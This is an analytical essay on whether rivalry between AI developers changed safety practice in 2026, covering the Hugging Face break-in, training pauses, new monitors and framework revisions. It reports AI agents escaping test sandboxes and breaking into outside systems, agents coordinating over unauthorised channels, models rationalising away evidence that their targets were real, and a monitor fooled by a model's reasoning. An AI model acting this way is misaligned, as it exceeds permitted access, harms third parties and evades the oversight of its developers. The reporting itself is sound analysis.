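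Journalists revealed a more serious fault to criticise when they reported that restricted access, the safeguard Anthropic was advertising for Mythos, had failed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) described a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group had used it regularly since then, though apparently not for hacking.

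Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected in June 2026 that Anthropic's governance was untested. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic has the power to choose most of the company's directors. Achiam's objection was fair, since nobody can know whether such a body will resist management until it has a reason to. But Anthropic could not have answered him by publishing a document, and OpenAI's own example was not reassuring. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

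Both companies were seeking investors that month. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing, and OpenAI filed for its own a week later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Doubts about who controls a company matter to prospective investors, so Achiam's criticism could have helped OpenAI commercially even if he meant it.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account, but most of the people it named did not work for a competing developer. They included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who posted a list of 13 points to investigate. Michele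 Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, warned that the whole industry should prepare for more incidents like this.

Schulman was the exception. He had co-founded OpenAI and was now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a much smaller developer. He asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its aims. An expert would think of these questions, and OpenAI could answer them from its records. None of the people demanding details in Forlini's article are from Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic.

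OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report afterward, but gave no date. In *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, James (2026) described a report that OpenAI took ten days to tell the victim which company's models were responsible.

Anthropic spoke about the industry instead. On July 23 Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangers in its models, told Fox Business that the whole industry should work with the government on standards for testing models before release. On July 27 Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On July 30 Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. PBS reported that two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

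These statements look different in light of that disclosure. Anthropic had presented itself as knowing how to test AI safely, although Claude had been getting into outsiders' systems during tests since April. It isn't clear what Graham and Amodei knew when they spoke. Graham may have known nothing, because Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Amodei may have known something, because he spoke on July 27 and the company had contacted the affected organisations by July 30. In their reported remarks, neither man criticised OpenAI by name, so this was not a clear case of selective blame.

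Their proposals also missed the main problem. Testing before release would not have prevented either company's break-ins, because they all happened during testing. Toner came closer to addressing it when she asked for more visibility into how AI companies use their own models internally, and "not just testing before they release products".

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews. The admission was embarrassing, but it also challenged labs that had not yet looked. Jake Moore of the security company ESET, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, was cynical about the timing and thought that the publicity OpenAI had received made it easier for Anthropic to admit the same fault. If he is right, OpenAI's candour helped a rival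 to be honest, which is good for safety whatever Anthropic's motives were.

Other companies used OpenAI's incident to argue for open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, described an open letter urging the US government not to ban them. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and OpenAI and Google joined later, but Anthropic did not. Supporters of open models could point out that Anthropic's safeguards had hindered the victim of the attack. James reports that Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack records for Hugging Face, which then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Still, Perrigo notes that people can sometimes remove the safeguards from an open model, so the example doesn't show that open models are safer overall.

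### What criticism changed

In three of the seven cases, a change followed rivals' criticism: xAI's report, OpenAI's Pentagon contract and OpenAI's promise of a technical report. Each time, the complaint was about something specific that the criticized company could produce or rewrite. Attacks on motive or character led to replies and counterattacks.

Seven prominent cases are too few to establish a rule, and rivals were never the only critics. A missing document is also one of the easiest faults to fix. When xAI finally set a limit on dishonesty, the model it was already selling met it. Some carmakers responded in much the same way when they strengthened only the side of the car that the crash test hit, although their change did protect drivers. A critic would have to name the safeguard to change practice as well as paperwork, and someone would have to check that it worked, as the blogger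 did with Grok.

### Expertise and sincerity

Rivals are still worth listening to because few people outside the frontier developers have tested frontier models enough to judge whether a system card leaves out something important. Goldman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have at times tested each other's models, so some of this expertise is available without a public dispute.

Many people who criticise competitors also worry about their own employers. More than 1,300 people signed the employees' letter about slowing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Its request would constrain the signatories' own companies, so the letter is hard to explain as an attack on rivals. Similar worries existed before the current rivalry became so intense. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly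 severe.

Sincere critics can be selective too. A researcher may criticise a competitor for skipping a report but forgive the same lapse at their own company, because they know about the deadlines and good intentions behind it. People can also lose their jobs for criticising their employer in public, but rarely for criticising a rival. We should therefore expect to hear too little from staff about their own companies, even if all of them are honest.

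### Does safety talk serve regulatory advantage?

Critics also accuse developers of talking about danger to get rules that hurt their competitors. In August 2025 Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", as Fortune (2025) reported. (Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve a company or industry rather than the public.) David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" on October 14, after its co-founder Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Amodei answered with a statement stressing Anthropic's work with the government, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

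The argument resumed in August 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

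Amodei replied that whether a rule concentrates power depends on what it requires. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, itself included, and help smaller ones. California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and the federal testing Anthropic supports would be stricter for the most capable models. Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power without regulation too, because the best models need enormous amounts of computing. In his view, fair institutions could limit the power of the companies that have that computing.

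Sacks answered that a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans wait for driving licences, would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

Amodei's reply is convincing about start-ups, since a law that exempts small companies is unlikely to drive them out of business, but it is less convincing about large competitors. Anthropic already published a safety framework when SB 53 passed, so the law required less new work from it than from a developer with weaker safety practices. In July Amodei had also called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's output). Those controls would mostly burden Anthropic's competitors, and he did not discuss them in his August defence.

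His accusers have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if governments restrict AI less, and Sacks is a technology investor. But a rule can benefit its supporters and still protect the public, just as crash tests benefit the insurers who pay for them and also protect drivers. Anthropic's proposals are better judged by whether they would reduce harm at a reasonable cost, which doesn't depend on whether Sacks or Amodei is right about the company's motives.

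## Did AI developers change their practice after each other's incidents in 2026?

Earlier criticism from rivals had mostly led AI developers to publish or rewrite documents. But in the six weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training and testing and put new monitors on their models. We need the order of events to judge whether competition had anything to do with this.

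### From July to September

Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI's staff connected it to one of their own cybersecurity tests, and they told the public the next day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant.

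Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It began telling the victims on July 27, the day Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, and it told the public on July 30. In its post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for disclosing, then listed ways in which its own case looked better, including that the break-ins seemed closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour.

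Anthropic took back much of that comparison in September. In a longer assessment, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January. The July search had missed some records, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for an outside review. A second search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

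Other developers had incidents too. On August 4 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models during testing. Google's incident was the last of the four to become public. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. That was more than eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and it isn't clear how much of the delay was because Google didn't know what its models had done.

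On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow Astra's development. On August 14, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new report. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had also paused some training.

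### What they stopped and what they added

The table lists what each company announced. "Training" here means training by trial and error.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training paused | Its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until August 28 | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, for "several weeks" |
| Other work paused | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; its own tests, briefly |
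| New monitoring | All training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Real-time detection of attempts to escape a test |
| Response to an alarm | Alert within 30 minutes, then up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm | Block the action, end the task and alert a person |
| Network restrictions | Stronger separation of risky work from the internet and internal networks | Computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default |
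| Staff | An unspecified number moved to security, safety and alignment | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, starting in April |
| Still paused in early September | Some smaller experimental runs | Some high-risk training environments |

The engineers and most of the network restrictions in Anthropic's column were part of its April security effort, for which it also paused most new product features. Most teams had met the effort's goals by early summer. But Anthropic admits that it overlooked tests, especially those run by other companies, and all four break-ins happened during tests that an outside partner had built.

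OpenAI already monitored many of its most important training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the break-in happened. The change was therefore mainly to extend monitoring to more of its activity, which is why OpenAI expects monitoring to add about a fifth to its computing costs for the models it monitors.

Under OpenAI's rules, an agent could do something dangerous for up to an hour before anyone had to stop it. A response within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the attack went on for days. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got in. But it made that estimate after studying this incident, and a different attack might be quicker or harder to recognise.

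Anthropic published a less flattering test of its own monitors. The new real-time system reliably caught the behaviour, but a new monitor that reviews records afterwards missed the worst of the incidents. The model's own reasoning had led this monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic probably would not have published this result if it cared only about appearances.

Both companies also say their newer models behave better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. In Anthropic's re-creation of its worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models caused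 harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

### What outsiders confirmed

OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

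The review is good evidence about the incident. OpenAI shared over a thousand complete records with the investigators. It could remove confidential information from the text, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. However, the review mostly covered the week of July 7 to 13. It did not cover OpenAI's repairs, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's own report. Everything in the table above is therefore based only on the companies' own statements.

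Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks at first, both sides can extend it, METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. These terms are closer to what METR wants, which The Decoder reports is for investigators to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data. Anthropic may have wanted to improve on its rival's terms, or it may have had more time to negotiate. It was already talking to METR on July 30, almost four weeks before the OpenAI review came out, so it wasn't copying a review that the public had praised. Like OpenAI's review, however, Anthropic's covers the incidents and not whether the new safeguards work.

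Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Even a full audit of the new controls would not solve that problem.

### Which came first?

Judging by the dates, the companies' own incidents best explain their first steps. OpenAI halted risky runs on its research computers immediately after the break-in, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious records. The employees' letter on July 28 and OpenAI's August 7 announcement of its concern about Astra both came later, so they can't explain these steps.

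OpenAI nevertheless partly denied that the incident had prompted its new safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company told journalists on August 18 that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards "in response to this incident and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model". The second statement is more believable, because the August 18 announcement described work that OpenAI had stopped straight after the incident. A company preparing to sell shares may want its safeguards to look planned in advance, though the spokesperson may only have meant that Astra would have required many of them anyway.

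OpenAI's safety framework explains the restrictions on Astra. It had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI pausing work on those grounds. But on August 18 OpenAI described its two-week training pause as already over, so the pause must have begun by August 4, at least three days before the company announced its concern about Astra. Staff could have seen early results before the announcement, so the framework may still have contributed to the training pause. A safety framework can't explain Anthropic's pause, since Anthropic had just said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary.

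The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out before the pauses and could have contributed to them, although it did not ask any company to stop training immediately. A copy of the signatory list that a GitHub user saved the day the letter appeared, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three quarters of the signatories worked at the two companies that later announced pauses.

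Staff pressure could explain that pattern, but the incidents could explain it equally well, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also the first to disclose break-ins. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), so some of the people applying the pressure were also deciding whether to pause. The letter may have made it easier to announce a slowdown that managers already wanted.

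Anthropic and OpenAI both filed in June to list their shares. The planned listings can explain why the companies wanted to look careful all summer, but not why either stopped a particular run in July or August. The listings also gave them a reason not to pause, since investors dislike delays. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, treats the need for capital as a motive for the companies' public warnings. That motive is a more plausible explanation for the warnings than for holding back their own products.

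Government attention may have influenced how openly OpenAI and Anthropic described their repairs. Dey of Reuters reports that, around the end of August, the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests and European regulators were in talks with both companies. Mills reports that the European Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies by September 1. But President Trump opposed a slowdown, and California didn't sue OpenAI over the break-in until November.

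Government pressure has since become more specific. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If more developers let in outside reviewers from now on, they may be responding to this pressure rather than to competition.

### What rivalry explains

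Competition for a reputation for safety doesn't seem to have caused the pauses. OpenAI's two-week pause must have started well before August 14, when Anthropic said that it needed no pause. Anthropic later described a pause of "several weeks" that had mostly ended by August 31. OpenAI's announcement came only 13 days before that date, so Anthropic's pause almost certainly began before the announcement. Neither company can have been responding to the other's public statement, though each could have heard privately what the other was doing.

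Anthropic had therefore probably already stopped some of its training when it said on August 14 that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The statement and the pause don't strictly contradict each other. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* explains that the August 14 statement was about pausing because models were becoming more capable, while Anthropic paused to give staff time to install monitoring and strengthen sandboxes. Still, readers in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic was not, and Axios presented it that way.

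Rivalry better explains when each company spoke. Anthropic had slowed itself down twice earlier in the year. It threw away three days of training on a model that had begun to cheat on its tasks, and two months later, in April, it imposed a freeze on training environments. It described both in a post on August 31, by which time a pause had become worth advertising. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a pause and won praise for it from Helen Toner, among others.

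The clearest effect one developer had on another came from sharing information. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records, strengthened its sandboxes, and built a test from part of the Hugging Face attack. It also thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. These precautions are invisible to customers, so they are what we would expect if developers really learn from each other's failures.

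This only partly supports the case for competition. A developer that learned of a competitor's break-in might search its own records out of caution, even if it had no reputation to defend. Anthropic said it wanted to find out whether Claude had done the same thing. Competition may have added urgency, since an outsider could have found the break-ins first, but we can't separate that motive from caution based on the timing.

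Google is a useful comparison because it took little part in the public quarrel. It had an incident in May, almost two hundred of its employees signed the letter, and it had the same published reports to learn from. Yet when Anthropic disclosed its pause, Nolan described it as only the second leading lab to reveal one. Google may have made changes that it didn't announce, as Anthropic did in the spring. If it didn't, staff pressure and published lessons were not enough to make it pause.

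### Pauses that nobody can check

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

The effect of an announced pause is hard to measure from outside. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for one group of models, while other research and product work continued. The public doesn't know what share of its computing this involved. If the paused runs used 30% of a developer's chips, and the developer moved two thirds of those chips to other training, total training would fall by only 10%. Outsiders would also need to know what the company had planned to do in those two weeks, because a pause during a planned gap between runs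 doesn't delay any training.

The company also decides when an ad hoc pause ends. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 after introducing new safety and security requirements that it had written itself. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company.

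Both companies gave something up by pausing. OpenAI says it lost time on frontier research, and experts told Forlini that the computing for its investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The criticism is that nobody could have caught either company exaggerating about their pauses. Anthropic seems to agree, since it called on August 31 for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing as soon as possible.

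### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to a slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two labs might each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each lab gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. According to The Decoder, the key point of the employees' letter is that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

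OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down unilaterally in the summer of 2026, which a simple prisoner's dilemma doesn't predict. But their pauses were short and partial, and a second break-in could have hurt them more than losing two weeks of training. The dilemma better describes a slowdown lasting months, during which a competitor could take the lead.

On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging developers to hold back the most advanced systems while researchers studied the dangers. In it he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay. Amodei also predicted that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, a prediction that some security experts called far-fetched.

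Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, adds that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. OpenAI representatives also told reporters that the talks had covered pausing development. If Lehane's dates are right, the talks began around the time the two companies publicly disagreed about whether anyone needed to pause.

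OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Yet Anthropic traces its search to OpenAI's public announcement, not to a private warning. Companies can warn each other only about problems they have recognised, and OpenAI did not recognise that what its own team had seen in May was a problem. Pooling raw records, as airlines do with flight data, would partly avoid this difficulty.

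OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also reportedly planning a joint standards body that would begin work by early 2027. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, replied to Amodei's essay that it would let "market-dominant" labs define the rules for everyone else. He has an interest in saying so, but a standard written by three companies could easily suit how they already work.

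### The antitrust exemption

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. In his essay, Amodei asked the government either to mediate or to grant a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Amodei and Lehane may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, since warning a competitor about a hazard is legally much safer than agreeing with it not to train a model. Just Security argues that uncertainty about the law discourages even useful cooperation.

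Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on July 23 that would let AI companies share information about certain risks and coordinate their responses. It covers cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and foreign companies' attempts to copy American models. It would still ban price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together, and prove that they qualified for the antitrust exemption, according to a summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Google is among the bill's supporters.

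The bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure but was not a response to it. Representative Bob Latta had already proposed a similar exemption in June. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would even have protected companies that coordinated delays to reduce risks. Copying by Chinese competitors was a large part of the case for the bill, and American developers have a commercial interest in stopping the copying, whether or not doing so makes AI safer.

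In September the sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Trump had called fears about AI "a hoax" two days after Amodei's essay. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, his administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Without an exemption, the companies can still exchange warnings, but a joint pause would carry legal as well as commercial risk.

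## Do safety promises survive competitive pressure?

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree on a pause, so restraint depends mostly on what each company has promised on its own. Anthropic has long argued that competition can strengthen such promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". He describes it as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like forces to get the rest of the industry to adopt them.

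Amodei gives several ways this could work. Other companies can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public accounts of risk help society oversee all the companies. He describes recruitment most fully. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail".

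That is plausible, since staff can judge a company's safety better than customers can. But it is Amodei's own account of conversations between other people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the company they rejected.

Amodei also acknowledges that although a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the added influence isn't worth the acceleration, because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate and because Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

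### Who copied whom?

Safety frameworks are a good test of the argument, since Anthropic published the first one and the dates are public.

| Developer | First framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The Bletchley summit had taken place a month earlier |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The Seoul summit took place that month |
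| Meta | February 2025 | The Paris summit took place that month |
| xAI | August 2025 | New European Union rules took effect that month |

OpenAI's three-month lag fits the idea that it was following Anthropic. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's policy a likely "substantial catalyst" for later frameworks. But Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley, so OpenAI had another reason to write one.

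The timing of the later frameworks suggests that governments prompted them. In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the month of that summit. If they had only been matching a competitor, they would probably not have published at the same time. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) attributes the similarity of the documents partly to this international process and partly to a small group of researchers who move between companies.

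Still, Anthropic had already written the kind of document the governments were asking for. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced legislators more than it influenced competitors.

The frameworks have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, which required stronger safeguards before release.

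A company can also make its safety standard easier to meet. In the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, according to its public revision history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic explained that few employees would be capable of the theft and that the main dangers lay elsewhere. That may be right, but the company was about to be bound by the standard it was writing, so it is hard to tell whether it was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

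### The promise to stop

The promise to stop is the part of a safety framework that is hardest for a lab to keep. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since made their promises depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI moved first, adding a clause in April 2025 that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it requires few safeguards if the competitor has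 almost none.

Anthropic made a bigger change on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

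Anthropic's stated reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. It says that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

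Yet Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to need to, before a careless competitor had forced it to choose. This is weaker evidence for a race to the bottom than a company abandoning a safeguard to win back customers would be, but it is stronger evidence against a race to the top, because the developer that published the first framework did not expect its example to be enough.

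In place of the old promise, Anthropic listed three situations in which it would respond to competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
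| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A "significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |

("Highly capable" originally meant, roughly, able to compress two years of AI progress into one.)

The third row puts the race to the top in writing, but no delay enforces it. The table also leaves out the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic promises no delay. The second row's condition is harder to meet than it looks, because every competitor must be careful. If there were four competitors, each independently 80% likely to be careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about competitors' internal safeguards, which outsiders rarely see.

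*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, reports that many outsiders still thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. The defence is fair about the text, but if the warning was always there, the original promise gave competitors little reason to expect Anthropic to hold back, and so little reason to hold back themselves.

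Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the competition they now cite. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism is too sweeping, since Anthropic supported some regulation, including SB 53. But only a law could have solved the problem Anthropic describes, because a law would have applied to careless developers too.

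### Revisions after February

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July, and not every revision loosened it. In April it gave the trust that chooses most of its directors the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its three commitments don't cover, but this creates no duty, since it was already free to pause.

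The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the latest found, narrows the danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, but other obstacles, such as a chip shortage, halve it, so overall progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic now says this would not cross the threshold, even though progress would be half as fast without the tools. It reasons that the threshold is meant to catch a dramatic acceleration, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. But progress could accelerate suddenly if the obstacles went away.

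The same version lets Anthropic show unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, who still get a lightly redacted copy. This protects sensitive information as the company grows, but fewer people can notice if something important is missing.

Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. If Anthropic is right that the system performs that well, a public goal with a date produced a real safeguard without any threat to stop training. Another goal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development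 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is a policy on the pace of development.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to the break-in and to Astra's hacking ability. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses trial and error. That would be stricter than requiring it only for models near a danger threshold. But OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the proposal into rules, and it called fully rigorous documentation an aspiration.

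On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks and could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pushed back the model's training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had caused it.

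In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it then paused more than once that same year. Anyone judging the company by its framework alone would have got the wrong impression. Still, competitors can infer little from a voluntary pause about whether another will follow, and a promise was supposed to give them that information.

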